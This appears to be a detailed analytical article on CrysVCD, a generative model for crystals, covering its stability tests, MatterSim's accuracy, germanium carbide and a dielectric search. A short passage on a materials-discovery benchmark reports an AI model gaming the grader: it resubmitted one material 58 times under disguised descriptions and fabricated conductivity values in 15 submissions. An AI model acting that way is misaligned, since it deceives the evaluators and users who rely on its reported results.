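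Accuracy also drops for larger cells. On a dataset with up to 52 atoms per cell, DiffCSP matched only 12.2 percent of the structures with one attempt per structure. *DSADiff* (2026) criticizes DiffCSP and related models for taking little account of how complex a crystal is and how unevenly the elements appear in the training data. Another successor, EquiCSP, adds a symmetry that DiffCSP lacks. *Equivariant Diffusion for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2024) explains that the three lattice vectors have no natural order, so swapping them should only swap the coordinates. CrysVCD could use a newer model of this kind in its second stage.

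### Fine-tuning on stable and unstable crystals

MP-20 contains no crystals far above the hull and no labels for phonon stability, so a model trained on it gets no examples of the mistakes it is likely to make. Cheng and colleagues used a feedback loop to provide these examples. They first trained CrysVCD without a stability target and had it generate a varied set of crystals. They then tested these crystals with MatterSim, labelled each as stable or unstable, and added both kinds to the data for a second round of training. In this round, the model learned to generate crystals for a given label, so users can ask for stable ones.

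The unstable crystals are useful because they resemble the stable ones. With only the stable crystals, the model would have had more good examples but no information about what distinguishes them from unstable ones. Cheng and colleagues describe the procedure as a closed loop, which could run many times, but the preprint covers only one pass.

The network represents the label as a list of numbers and adds it to the description of every atom. For a yes-or-no property such as phonon stability, the model learns two lists. For a continuous property such as energy above hull, it calculates the list from the desired value. The formula model accepts the same kind of target, so fine-tuning can change both the formulas CrysVCD writes and the structures it builds from them.

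### The guidance formula

A network trained in this way may follow the label only weakly. Cheng and colleagues strengthened its effect with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique from image generation. If h stands for the label "stable", they aim for structures with the probability

p_w(X, L | h) ∝ p(h | X, L)^w × p(X, L)

where p(X, L) is the probability of a structure without any target, p(h | X, L) is the probability that the structure deserves the label, and w is the guidance weight. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

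Suppose a formula has two possible arrangements that the model would otherwise produce equally often. The first has a 90 percent chance of being stable and the second 30 percent. With w = 1, the model produces them in a ratio of 0.9 to 0.3, or three to one, so the first makes up 75 percent of the output. With w = 2, the ratio is 0.81 to 0.09, or nine to one, and the first makes up 90 percent. Cheng and colleagues used w = 2.

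The model has no separate network for p(h | X, L), but Bayes' rule replaces this term with the ratio p(X, L | h) / p(X, L), which gives

p_w(X, L | h) ∝ p(X, L | h)^w × p(X, L)^(1 − w)

At each step a diffusion model needs the score, which is the direction in which to shift the atoms and the lattice to make the structure more probable. Mathematically, the score is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multipliers:

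guided score = w × conditional score + (1 − w) × unconditional score

With w = 2, this becomes

guided score = 2 × conditional score − unconditional score

The same expression equals the conditional score plus the difference between the two scores, so the program doubles the change that the label makes. If the unconditional score would move an atom by 0.01 along one edge of the cell and the conditional score would move it by 0.03, the guided score moves it by 2 × 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.05.

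Guidance requires running the network twice at every step, once with the label and once with zeros in its place. A higher guidance weight also concentrates the output on the structures that the model rates as most likely to be stable, which tends to reduce variety.

### The two stability tests

For the energy test, Cheng and colleagues used a small version of MatterSim with about one million adjustable weights. They relaxed each crystal until the force on every atom was at most 0.01 eV per angstrom (an angstrom, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), then compared its energy with the hull from the Materials Project. After fine-tuning, 85 percent of the crystals had an energy above hull below 0.1 eV per atom. They fine-tuned two versions of the model, using stricter thresholds of 0 and −0.05 eV per atom, but do not say which version reached 85 percent. They also do not give the percentage before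 fine-tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The phonon test used a larger version of MatterSim, with about five million weights, and a stricter relaxation to 0.003 eV per angstrom. A crystal that did not settle within 200 steps counted as unstable. For the others, the program moved atoms by 0.1 angstroms in a block at least 20 angstroms wide in each direction and calculated the phonon frequencies from the resulting forces. A crystal failed if it had even one imaginary frequency above 0.01 terahertz (THz). The share of crystals that passed rose from 49 percent before fine-tuning to 68 percent afterwards.

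MIT News calls the 68 percent figure "mechanical stability", although it comes from phonon calculations. MIT News also describes metastability, the 85 percent figure, as whether a material "stays in a stable state when undisturbed", which fits the phonon test better than the hull test.

The rise from 49 to 68 percent reduces the number of candidates a researcher has to generate and test for each phonon-stable crystal:

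before fine-tuning: 1 / 0.49 = 2.04

after fine-tuning: 1 / 0.68 = 1.47

A search for 1,000 phonon-stable crystals would need about 1,470 candidates instead of 2,040, or 28 percent fewer. Running the network twice at every step offsets very little of this reduction in computation, because the phonon test takes much longer than generation. *PhononBench* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of phonon stability in AI-generated crystals, measured both times. DiffCSP generated a crystal about every 1.3 seconds, while a phonon calculation with MatterSim took 144 seconds on average. By these timings, the test accounts for about 99 percent of the computation even without DFT, which supports Mouyang Cheng's estimate that validation takes most of the computation.

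The saving is still far from the order of magnitude that MIT News mentions. Fine-tuning improves the yield of phonon-stable crystals by a factor of 1.4, and the charge filter improves it by at best about 1.3 under ordinary tests. Together they give a factor of 1.8, before counting the one-time work of labelling the crystals and retraining the model.

### What caused the improvement

In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested the valence stage separately from the fine-tuning by comparing crystals from plain DiffCSP with crystals from CrysVCD before any fine-tuning. The CrysVCD crystals had lower energies above hull overall. Both generators use the same diffusion model, so the researchers attribute the difference to balanced charges. They show the difference only as two distributions and don't give a stability rate for either generator.

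Other differences between the two generators could contribute, since CrysVCD's formulas come from a separate network that learned from a narrower range of elements and compounds. Testing CrysVCD with the filter switched off would isolate the effect of charge balance, but the preprint doesn't include this test. Mastej and colleagues found a small energy difference between balanced and unbalanced crystals, which suggests that the filter alone would have little effect.

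The preprint's evidence supports fine-tuning as the cause of the rise in phonon stability from 49 to 68 percent, since the valence stage was present both before and after fine-tuning. Heather Kulik, however, told MIT News that putting a language model at the beginning can "significantly enhance the ratio of stable materials generated". The fine-tuned formula model may have chosen compounds that are easier to stabilize, or the diffusion model may have become better at arranging the same compounds. Giving both versions of the diffusion model the same list of formulas would separate these effects.

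The mix of alloys and ionic compounds could also affect the pass rate. Han and colleagues found that crystals containing oxygen, fluorine or chlorine failed the phonon test especially often, and that crystals with more elements failed more often than those with fewer. Crystals in a batch with more alloys might therefore pass more often even if their atoms were arranged no better. Cheng and colleagues do not report separate pass rates for alloys and ionic compounds.

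Han and colleagues' results for plain DiffCSP seem to provide the missing baseline. With the same cutoff of 0.01 THz, 27.9 percent of its crystals were phonon-stable, compared with 49 percent for CrysVCD before fine-tuning. However, the two groups tested their crystals differently. Han and colleagues first removed crystals already in the training data, which probably lowered their rate, and left out those that failed to relax, which probably raised it.

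They also moved atoms by only 0.01 Å in the phonon calculation, a tenth of the distance in CrysVCD's test. The distance can affect the result when an unstable crystal sits on a low ridge between two nearby valleys. A small push produces a force away from the ridge, but a push that carries the atoms past the bottom of a valley produces a force back towards the ridge, which makes the crystal look stable. CrysVCD's test could therefore miss some distortions smaller than about 0.1 Å.

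The cutoff also has a large effect on the phonon-stability rate, so the rate is hard to interpret without it. When Han and colleagues relaxed the cutoff from 0.01 to 0.1 THz, DiffCSP's rate rose from 27.9 to 43.9 percent, an increase almost as large as CrysVCD's gain from fine-tuning.

Mingda Li told MIT News that the method can improve stability in "any kind of model". The preprint contains results only for DiffCSP, so the announcement is the only source for the claim that other generators improved. The formula stage could work with another structure model fairly directly, but the fine-tuning would have to start again because the new model would make its own mistakes and need its own labelled examples.

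### Joint stability and novelty

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many crystals passed both tests. At most 15 percent failed the hull test and at most 32 percent failed the phonon test. If these percentages described the same batch, the share that passed both would be 53 percent if no crystal failed both tests, and 68 percent if every crystal that failed the hull test also failed the phonon test. If the tests were statistically independent, it would be about 58 percent (0.85 × 0.68).

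However, the two figures may come from different batches. The preprint's supplement describes fine-tuning on "phonon stability or energy above the hull", which suggests a separate model for each. Fewer than 85 percent of the crystals from a model fine-tuned for phonon stability might pass the hull test, and the share passing both tests could then fall below 53 percent.

The preprint also gives no stable, unique and novel rate. This is a serious omission for a model fine-tuned and guided towards stability. A model that merely copied MP-20 would score close to 100 percent on CrysVCD's energy test and would probably do well on the phonon test too. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 10,000 known semiconductors with DFT, and 82 percent were phonon-stable. Without a novelty rate, readers can't tell how much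 of the 85 and 68 percent consists of new materials.

Cheng and colleagues do not state how many crystals they tested either. The phonon result is unlikely to be due to chance, though. Even with only 100 crystals in each group, a rise from 49 to 68 percent would be nearly three times the expected random error.

### MatterSim's accuracy

MatterSim labeled the fine-tuning data and also evaluated the results. If it wrongly labels certain unstable crystals as stable, fine-tuning teaches the generative model to produce more of them, and MatterSim then counts those as stable too. The measured stability rate would rise even though the real rate had not.

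Cheng and colleagues checked MatterSim's hull energies on crystals from MP-20. Nearly all of the values fell below 0.1 eV per atom, in agreement with DFT. But every crystal in this check was already known to be below 0.1 eV, so a program that called everything stable would also have passed. The check shows that MatterSim seldom rejects a stable crystal, but not how often it accepts an unstable one. Loew and colleagues found that MatterSim's energies differed from DFT by 0.029 eV per atom on average, so it cannot reliably separate crystals close to the cutoff, such as one at 0.09 and one at 0.11.

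The evidence is better for phonons. Loew and colleagues compared seven machine-learned potentials with DFT and found MatterSim the most accurate overall. They also compared two common DFT variants, PBE and PBEsol, to see how much the standard method's results depend on the variant used. Han and colleagues later ran DFT phonon calculations on 120 AI-generated crystals, which are closer to what CrysVCD produces.

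| Comparison | Stable crystals recognized | Unstable crystals passed as stable |
|---|---|---|
| MatterSim and DFT, known semiconductors (Loew and colleagues) | 95% | 25% |
| Two variants of DFT, same crystals (Loew and colleagues) | 97% | 24% |
| MatterSim and DFT, AI-generated crystals, cutoff 0.01 THz (Han and colleagues) | 97.6% | 25.4% |

MatterSim rarely classifies a stable crystal as unstable, but it classifies about one in four unstable crystals as stable. The two variants of DFT give conflicting results about as often, so part of this error comes from borderline crystals whose stability no standard calculation can settle.

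These error rates allow a rough correction of CrysVCD's figures. If a share p of the crystals is stable according to DFT, the share that passes MatterSim's test should be

0.976 × p + 0.254 × (1 − p)

If this equals the published rates of 0.49 before fine-tuning and 0.68 after it, the true rates p would be about 0.33 and 0.59. Both are lower than the published ones, but the gain is larger, because false passes make up more of the total when few crystals are stable.

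The correction assumes that MatterSim's error rates are the same before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning loop may favour crystals that MatterSim misclassifies. If the true rate were still 33 percent, MatterSim would have to pass about 54 percent of the fine-tuned model's unstable crystals, more than twice its usual rate. This seems unlikely, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. DFT phonon calculations on a random sample of perhaps 100 crystals from each version of the model would give a much more reliable answer than this arithmetic.

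Other recent work raises doubts about CrysVCD's strict cutoff. *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles* (2026) puts MatterSim's average error in a crystal's highest phonon frequency at 0.87 THz. *MatterSim-MT* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of about 1 THz for a successor trained on 35 million structures, nearly six times as many as the original. That test used different crystals and a different variant of DFT as the reference. Stability depends on the lowest frequencies, where errors may be smaller, but a cutoff of 0.01 THz is probably still finer than the potential can resolve.

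A strict cutoff can reject real materials. In the same work on synthesizability, MatterSim predicted imaginary frequencies in 79 of 398 two-element structures, even with a looser cutoff of 0.3 THz. Several of the rejected structures have been made in experiments. *VibroML* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for automated phonon calculations, warns that a cutoff of zero may produce too many false alarms with machine-learned potentials, and recommends DFT for final confirmation. Some of the 32 percent of crystals that CrysVCD's test rejected may therefore be stable.

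Accuracy also varies with the type of material and the quantity predicted. *MLIP Arena* (2025) tested potentials on 505 single-layer materials, and most of the potentials wrongly classified many stable materials as unstable. *A Comprehensive Assessment and Benchmark Study of Large Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) found that MatterSim predicted forces less accurately than some competitors but did reasonably well on the stiffness values that determine phonons, perhaps because its errors partly cancel. These errors may not cancel for unfamiliar crystals or for other properties, such as thermal conductivity, which CrysVCD's developers also calculated with MatterSim.

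### Stability predictions in the laboratory

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tested such predictions in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They melted elements together in an electric arc to try to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list on or near the hull. Only eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in a slightly less stable one, and three of these were already known.

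The researchers also calculated phonons with the same five-million-weight version of MatterSim that CrysVCD uses. For eight of the 34 compounds, every structure below the hull had imaginary frequencies, and none of these eight formed. If phonons were unrelated to whether a compound forms, there would be about a 9 percent chance of this result, so it is encouraging but not conclusive. YCoSi3, a compound of yttrium, cobalt and silicon, gives more specific support. Its predicted structure had imaginary frequencies, and the sample instead formed a structure with slightly higher energy and no imaginary frequencies.

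Of the 26 compounds that the phonon test did not rule out, 18 still failed to form. A common reason was disorder, in which two elements mix at random on sites that the prediction assigns to one or the other. Neither of CrysVCD's tests can detect this, because both start from an ordered crystal. Di Gianluca and colleagues estimated the risk of disorder with another model that needs only the formula. Eleven compounds had a low risk, lay below the hull of one large database and passed the phonon test, and eight of them formed. The researchers found this combination of criteria by looking back at the same 34 compounds, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Because the disorder model doesn't need a structure, CrysVCD could apply it right after the charge filter, before running diffusion.

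## The search for a heat conductor: germanium carbide

Cheng and colleagues used CrysVCD to search for dielectrics and, separately, for crystals that conduct heat but not electricity. Chips need the second kind because nearly all the electrical energy a chip uses turns into heat, which has to pass through the layers around the transistors before a cooler can remove it. Copper conducts heat well but would short-circuit any wiring it touched. Silicon dioxide glass, a common insulator in chips, blocks current but conducts heat poorly.

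Ju Li told MIT News that cooling takes 30 percent of the energy used in data centres. A better heat conductor inside a chip could reduce that energy by letting the coolant run warmer, since warmer coolant takes less energy to supply. The data centre would still have to remove the same amount of heat.

A material's thermal conductivity k, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/m/K), determines the temperature difference needed to push heat through it. For a layer of thickness d and a heat flow q per unit of area,

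ΔT = q × d / k

If a chip gives off 100 watts per square centimetre through a layer 0.1 millimetres thick, the temperature difference across the layer is 100/k kelvin, where k is the layer's thermal conductivity in W/m/K. That difference would be 71 kelvin for silicon dioxide glass, which has a conductivity of about 1.4 W/m/K, and one kelvin for a material at 100 W/m/K, the target in CrysVCD's search.

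### How vibrations carry heat

In a metal, moving electrons carry most of the heat, so good heat conductors are usually good electrical conductors too. In an insulator, the heat travels as phonons, the same collective vibrations that determine phonon stability. In a simplified form, the conductivity is

k = (1/V) × Σ C × v² × τ

where the sum runs over all the phonon modes in a crystal of volume V. C is the heat capacity of a mode, v is its speed in the direction of the heat flow, and τ is the average time before a collision scatters it.

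Light atoms and strong bonds increase v. A mass M on a spring of stiffness K vibrates at a frequency proportional to √(K/M), and the speed of waves along a chain of such masses follows the same rule. Making the atoms a quarter as heavy therefore doubles v and quadruples v².

Small unit cells help a crystal conduct heat because they have fewer kinds of vibration. A cell with N atoms has three acoustic branches, in which neighbouring atoms move almost together, as in a sound wave. The other 3N − 3 branches are optical, and in these the atoms within a cell move against one another. A four-atom cell therefore has 9 optical branches, while a 20-atom cell has 57. Optical phonons are usually slow, and they add to the number of phonons that acoustic phonons can collide with.

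Collisions must also conserve energy. When two phonons merge, the resulting phonon's frequency must equal the sum of theirs. Suppose the acoustic phonons in a crystal have frequencies up to 10 THz. If the optical frequencies start at 15 THz, some pairs of acoustic phonons can merge into an optical phonon. If they start at 21 THz, no pair can, so the acoustic phonons travel further before they scatter.

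A large difference in mass between the elements widens this gap. *Thermal conductivity and large isotope effect in GaN from first principles* (2012) attributes the weak scattering in gallium nitride to stiff bonds and to gallium having about five times the mass of nitrogen. Germanium has about six times the mass of carbon, so it widens the gap in germanium carbide (GeC) even though it is not a light element.

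### The experts' selection

Cheng and colleagues used these principles to choose training examples. From MP-20 they selected crystals with lighter elements, strong covalent or mixed bonds and fewer than 12 atoms in the unit cell. They left out metals and substances that are normally gases. They then fine-tuned CrysVCD on this subset and set a target conductivity of 100 W/m/K. The conductivities of the generated crystals shifted upwards, towards those of the selected crystals.

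The experts' selection could explain much of this shift. The same subset was both the training data and the benchmark, so the result mainly shows that the model can imitate the crystals it was given. A model that had learned only to use light elements and small cells would also produce better heat conductors.

To show what the conductivity target adds, the researchers could apply their rules to crystals from the original model or fine-tune on the same subset without conductivity values. The preprint includes neither comparison, and it does not give the share of generated crystals with thermal conductivity above 100 W/m/K.

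Mouyang Cheng told MIT News that getting more than 50 percent of the materials in a search to meet two goals is hard, and that earlier searches often reached only a single-digit percentage. The preprint does not report how many of CrysVCD's crystals were both stable and good heat conductors, so it is unclear whether this search did better.

### Hexagonal GeC

The researchers chose a hexagonal form of GeC as their main example. They report a thermal conductivity of 183 W/m/K and a band gap of 2.34 eV. The band gap is about twice that of silicon, so the pure material conducts electricity poorly. They attribute the high thermal conductivity partly to the gap between the acoustic and optical phonon frequencies. In *First principles investigation of high thermal conductivity in hexagonal germanium carbide(2H-GeC)*, Muthaiah and Garg (2021) calculated that this gap is about 10 THz wide in one hexagonal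 form.

The table compares GeC with other materials, using the 0.1-millimetre layer from the example above. The values for silicon and silicon carbide are cited in *First-principles Calculations of High Thermal Conductivity in Germanium Carbide Channel Materials* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Those for diamond, copper and glass are typical textbook values at room temperature.

| Material | Thermal conductivity (W/m/K) | Temperature difference across the layer (K) | Electrical behaviour |
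|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | about 2,200 | 0.05 | Insulator |
| Silicon carbide | 450 | 0.22 | Semiconductor, wide band gap |
| Copper | about 400 | 0.25 | Metal |
| Hexagonal GeC (calculated) | 183 | 0.55 | Semiconductor, wide band gap |
| Silicon | 150 | 0.67 | Semiconductor |
| Silicon dioxide glass | about 1.4 | 71 | Insulator |

GeC would conduct heat about 20 percent better than silicon, but less than half as well as copper and about a twelfth as well as diamond. Diamond is expensive, which is one reason to look for alternatives. However, silicon carbide is already a mainstream material in power electronics, and its thermal conductivity is about two and a half times the preprint's figure for GeC.

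The band gap may be larger than the preprint's figure because Cheng and colleagues used the PBE variant of DFT, which usually underestimates band gaps. *Electronic and structural properties of group IV materials and their polytypes* (Ziembicki, Scharoch and colleagues, 2024) reports calculated gaps between 2.89 and 3.25 eV for three hexagonal forms. Cheng and colleagues don't specify which form CrysVCD generated.

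### A rediscovered crystal

GeC is absent from MP-20 but present in the full Materials Project, so CrysVCD rediscovered a known hypothetical crystal. This is some evidence that the model can go beyond its training examples, though only slightly. Silicon carbide has the same proportions and arrangement of bonds, and germanium is directly below silicon in the periodic table, so a simple program that swaps similar elements in known crystals could also have proposed GeC.

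Charge balance explains little of the result. The Materials Project (2020) describes cubic GeC as Ge4+ and C4−, whose charges balance. If germanium is on CrysVCD's list of alloy elements, as carbon is, the charge filter doesn't apply to GeC.

GeC is probably missing from MP-20 because it is too unstable. According to *Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder for Periodic Material Generation* (2021), the dataset includes only crystals from a database of mostly experimental structures that lie less than 0.08 eV per atom above the hull. Ziembicki and colleagues calculated that GeC has 0.408 eV per atom more energy than separate germanium and carbon. Its energy above the hull must be at least about that large, because the separate elements are one of the combinations it competes with. The hexagonal and cubic forms differ in energy by only a few thousandths of an electronvolt, so this applies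 to both.

CrysVCD's best-known heat conductor is therefore about four times as far above the hull as the method's threshold of 0.1 eV per atom allows. The preprint gives no energy above hull for GeC. The crystal seems to be phonon-stable, since Muthaiah and Garg found no imaginary frequencies in the form they studied. Diamond is also phonon-stable and above the hull, but its excess energy is far smaller.

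### Earlier heat studies and the effect of isotopes

Cheng and colleagues state that GeC "has not been systematically studied for thermal transport". This is incorrect, since at least four groups had published calculations. Broido, Lindsay and Reinecke published results on GeC in 2013 and presented them in *First principles study of lattice thermal conductivity and large isotope effect*. *Born effective charge removed anomalous temperature dependence of lattice thermal conductivity* (2018) covers a single layer of GeC. Muthaiah and Garg studied a hexagonal form in 2021, and Lee and colleagues studied another in 2023.

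These studies also show that isotopes strongly affect how well GeC conducts heat. Natural germanium is a mixture of five isotopes with different masses, and these differences scatter phonons. The effect is small in most crystals because phonons collide with one another so often, but such collisions are rare in GeC, so isotopes cause most of the scattering.

Muthaiah and Garg calculated conductivities of 255 and 233 W/m/K along the two main directions of the natural crystal. With a single isotope of each element, the values rose to 1,396 and 1,135. The mixture of isotopes therefore causes about four fifths of the natural crystal's resistance to heat flow. Optical phonons carried about 46 percent of the heat in the purified crystal, which is unusually high, because they are fast and long-lived in GeC. Broido and colleagues likewise found that purification would raise GeC's conductivity by 450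 percent. The largest increase measured in any bulk crystal is 50 percent, in diamond.

The preprint's 183 W/m/K is fairly close to the values for natural GeC, but Cheng and colleagues do not mention isotopes. If their calculation left isotopes out, its result should be compared with the value for isotopically purified GeC, and the two would differ by a factor of six to eight. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that GeC conducts heat 1.26 times as well as silicon, which would correspond to about 189 W/m/K and supports a value near the preprint's. This comparison is rough, though, because their simulated blocks were at most 25 nanometres long.

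Purified GeC would be a far better heat conductor than copper, but separating germanium isotopes is expensive. The benefit would also shrink in thin layers, because phonons soon hit a surface. Muthaiah and Garg calculated a thermal conductivity of only about 65 to 70 W/m/K for a length of 100 nanometres.

### Attempts to make GeC

GeC is hard to make because carbon atoms bond more strongly to one another than to germanium. *Electronic structure evolution in dilute carbide Ge₁₋ₓCₓ alloys* (2019) describes how carbon tends to cluster during growth, even when researchers add only a small amount to germanium. Ziembicki and colleagues expect GeC to be considerably harder to produce than silicon carbide.

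Researchers have made several related materials. Yuan and Williams used laser pulses to deposit films of various compositions, including equal numbers of germanium and carbon atoms, but all the films were amorphous, meaning their atoms had no regular long-range order. *Chemical Synthesis of Metastable Germanium-Carbon Alloys Grown Heteroepitaxially on (100) Si* reports crystalline layers 30 to 120 nanometres thick, with at most 7 percent carbon. *Synthesis of nano-crystalline germanium carbide using radio frequency magnetron sputtering* (Gupta, Veettil and colleagues, 2015) describes a material made of very small crystals, which may be the closest to CrysVCD's crystal.

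None of these is a large, ordered crystal of GeC. This matters for cooling because disorder and the boundaries between small crystals scatter phonons, so even a film with the right composition could conduct heat much less well than the calculated crystal.

### MatterSim's error for heat conductors

Calculating thermal conductivity is harder than testing phonon stability. It requires knowing how stiff the bonds are and how that stiffness changes as the atoms move, because the change determines how phonons collide. Cheng and colleagues used MatterSim to calculate both when screening crystals, and DFT to check the promising ones.

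They measured MatterSim's accuracy with the symmetric relative mean error. For a single conductivity, the usual formula is

error = 2 × |k_MatterSim − k_DFT| / (k_MatterSim + k_DFT)

The error is zero when the two values agree and approaches 2 when one is far larger than the other. If DFT gave 183 W/m/K and MatterSim 100, the error would be 2 × 83 / 283, or 0.59. Overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give the same error.

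The average error on the experts' selection was 0.86, compared with a published value of 0.58 for general materials. For a single crystal, an error of 0.86 means that the MatterSim and DFT values differ by a factor of 2.5, while 0.58 means a factor of 1.8. A crystal with a MatterSim value of 100 W/m/K, the target, could plausibly have a DFT value of 40 or 250. The researchers suggest that errors grow at high conductivities, which are common among these crystals.

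The two averages may not be fully comparable. The standard benchmark for potentials applies the measure to each phonon mode's contribution, so an overestimate for one mode can't cancel an underestimate for another. The preprint refers to errors in the total conductivity, where they can cancel. If the averages were calculated in these different ways, MatterSim loses even more accuracy on heat conductors than a comparison of them indicates.

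Cheng and colleagues still consider MatterSim good enough for rapid screening, because its values correlate reasonably well with those from DFT. This correlation is enough for choosing which crystals to check next, but it is weaker support for the shift in the generated crystals' conductivities, because checking a few of the best candidates with DFT does not correct the whole distribution.

### Language models searching for heat conductors

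The company Discovered Materials takes a different approach to a similar problem. Its benchmark, *Material Discovery Bench*, tests whether general-purpose language models can find heat-conducting dielectrics for chips that stack memory and logic. Stacking shortens the distance data travels, but the insulating layers trap heat.

The models work as agents, in runs of 30 to 100 million tokens. A successful material needs a thermal conductivity above 20 W/m/K, a dielectric constant below 10, a minimum stiffness and phonon stability. The conductivity target is a fifth of CrysVCD's, but the material must also meet the other requirements. The published criteria do not include energy above hull, so a crystal as far above the hull as GeC could still pass.

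The seven models tested found more than 500 previously unknown materials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the most per run, averaging 4.0, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with 3.4. Both companies have since released newer models.

Some models also exploited weaknesses in the evaluation. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating blocks, which the novelty check did not recognize as duplicates. In another, it made up the thermal conductivity in 15 consecutive submissions, although the instructions required measured values and the grader would recalculate them.

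Unlike the CrysVCD search, the benchmark requires a recipe for making each material. A language model grades the recipes using criteria written by specialists in thin films, who also reviewed its grading. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 80 recipes for new materials, 65 were critically flawed, 14 were worth attempting but unlikely to succeed, and one was plausible. None of the other models produced a plausible recipe. Discovered Materials is now trying GPT-5.6 Sol's plausible recipe in its laboratory.

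## The search for a dielectric: CoSnO2

In a separate search, Cheng and colleagues used CrysVCD to look for crystals with a high dielectric constant. A dielectric is an insulator whose positive and negative charges shift slightly in opposite directions in an electric field. This shift partly cancels the field inside the material, so placing a dielectric between the two plates of a capacitor lets them store more charge at the same voltage. The dielectric constant ε is the ratio of that charge to the charge stored with a vacuum between the plates.

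A transistor's gate works like a capacitor, because its voltage draws charge into the channel through a thin insulating layer. The capacitance per unit of area is

C/A = ε₀ × ε / d

where d is the layer's thickness and ε₀ is a constant of nature. Manufacturers traditionally used silicon dioxide, which has an ε of only about 3.8, so they had to make the layer thinner to increase the capacitance. When the layer is only a few atoms thick, electrons leak through by quantum tunnelling. Hafnium dioxide has an ε of 20 to 30. At a value of 25, a layer 6.6 nanometres thick has the same capacitance as one nanometre of silicon dioxide.

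The material also needs a wide band gap, which limits leakage and lets it withstand higher voltages. Researchers often multiply ε by the band gap in electronvolts to rank candidates. Silicon dioxide, with a gap of about 8.1 eV, scores 31, and hafnium dioxide, with a gap of about 5.7 eV, scores around 140.

### Electronic and ionic parts

As Takigawa, Kiyohara and Kumagai (2025), in *Physics-Based Factorized Machine Learning for Predicting Ionic Dielectric Tensors*, explain, the dielectric constant has two parts in addition to the value of 1 for a vacuum:

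ε = 1 + ε(electronic) + ε(ionic)

The electronic part comes from electrons shifting relative to the nuclei. It tends to be larger when the band gap is small, so a material with a large electronic part usually insulates poorly. The ionic part comes from whole ions moving apart. It can reach several hundred and has no fixed relation to the band gap, so it is the better way to get both properties in one material. Takigawa and colleagues found 31 promising oxides in a search of 8,717, and in all of them the ionic part made up more than 90 percent of ε.

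### 944 crystals for two models

Cheng and colleagues took 944 crystals from MP-20 for which the Materials Project has dielectric data calculated with DFT. They used these crystals to fine-tune CrysVCD and to train a neural network that predicts ε from a crystal's structure, because calculating ε with DFT for every generated crystal would have taken too long. They then set a target ε of 50. According to the neural network, the generated crystals had clearly higher values than those in MP-20, and "a substantial number" exceeded 50, though the preprint gives no percentage.

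The researchers adapted the predictor from GNNOpt, a network that Mingda Li helped develop and that Hung, Okabe and colleagues (2024) describe in *Ensemble-Embedding Graph Neural Network for Direct Prediction of Optical Spectra from Crystal Structure*. GNNOpt links each atom to its neighbours within 6 angstroms and passes information along these links. It starts from each atom's mass, polarizability and covalent radius and learns how much weight to give each. The radius received more than 99 percent of the weight. The original network predicts how a crystal responds to light across a range of frequencies, while CrysVCD's version predicts a single number, the response to a constant electric field.

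Hung and colleagues also trained GNNOpt on 944 crystals from the Materials Project. The data came from *High-throughput optical absorption spectra for inorganic semiconductors* (2022), in which Yang, Horton and colleagues calculated how electrons in more than 1,000 compounds respond to light. Those calculations leave out the movement of the ions. If CrysVCD used the same 944 crystals, its dielectric constants include only the electronic part.

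The matching number is suggestive, but the data could plausibly have come from another source. In *High-throughput screening of inorganic compounds* (2017), Petousis, Mrdjenovich and colleagues added 1,056 compounds to the Materials Project with both parts of ε. They limited the set to cells of at most 20 atoms, so many of the compounds could also be in MP-20. Cheng and colleagues do not specify which data they used.

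A model trained only on electronic values could steer the search away from good insulators, because an oxide whose dielectric constant has an electronic part near 50 would probably have a very narrow band gap or none. Among the high-scoring oxides that Takigawa and colleagues list, the electronic part is between 2.5 and 6.7.

If the data do include the ionic part, the predictor's task is much harder. Takigawa and colleagues trained a network to predict the ionic part directly from the structures of 928 oxides, a dataset of similar size. It reached an R² of 0.411, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The R² rose to 0.911 when they predicted the ions' effective charges and the crystal's vibrations separately and combined them with a formula from physics. CrysVCD's predictor uses the direct approach, and Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy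 on unseen crystals as "reasonable".

### Rare values and shared errors

A target of 50 requires the generator to produce values that are rare in its training data. Riebesell, Surta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pushing the Pareto front of band gap and permittivity* that searching for extreme values of a single property forces a model to extrapolate, which makes its predictions less reliable.

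Even a fairly accurate predictor can produce mostly false hits when real ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated crystals have an ε above 50, and the predictor correctly places all 10 above 50 but also wrongly places 3 percent of the other 990 there. About 30 of its roughly 40 hits would then be false.

Training both models on the same crystals makes this worse, because they can learn the same mistake. If the few training crystals with high values happened to contain lead, the generator might add lead to reach the target, and the predictor might then rate the new crystals highly because of it. The upward shift would look the same whether the crystals had improved or the models shared an error. MatterSim has a similar double role in CrysVCD's stability tests, but it learned from millions of structures instead of 944.

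DFT calculations on a random sample of the crystals predicted to exceed 50 would show how many do. The preprint reports such a calculation for only one crystal, CoSnO2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their predicted values may differ from experimental ones and list the predictor's accuracy as something to improve.

Riebesell and colleagues argue that searching for two conflicting properties together can reduce the need to extrapolate. A crystal with an ε of 60 and a gap of 4 eV scores 240, their threshold for an exceptional material, although neither value is extreme. They used separate models for the two properties, then calculated 2,691 candidates with DFT, and 5.8 percent scored above 240. Nearly a quarter of the candidates turned out to have almost no band gap, even though the models had predicted they were not metals. Excluding those, 7.5 percent scored above 240.

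### The candidate CoSnO2

CoSnO2 is a compound of cobalt, tin and oxygen. Its charges balance if cobalt and tin are both +2:

1(+2) + 1(+2) + 2(−2) = 0

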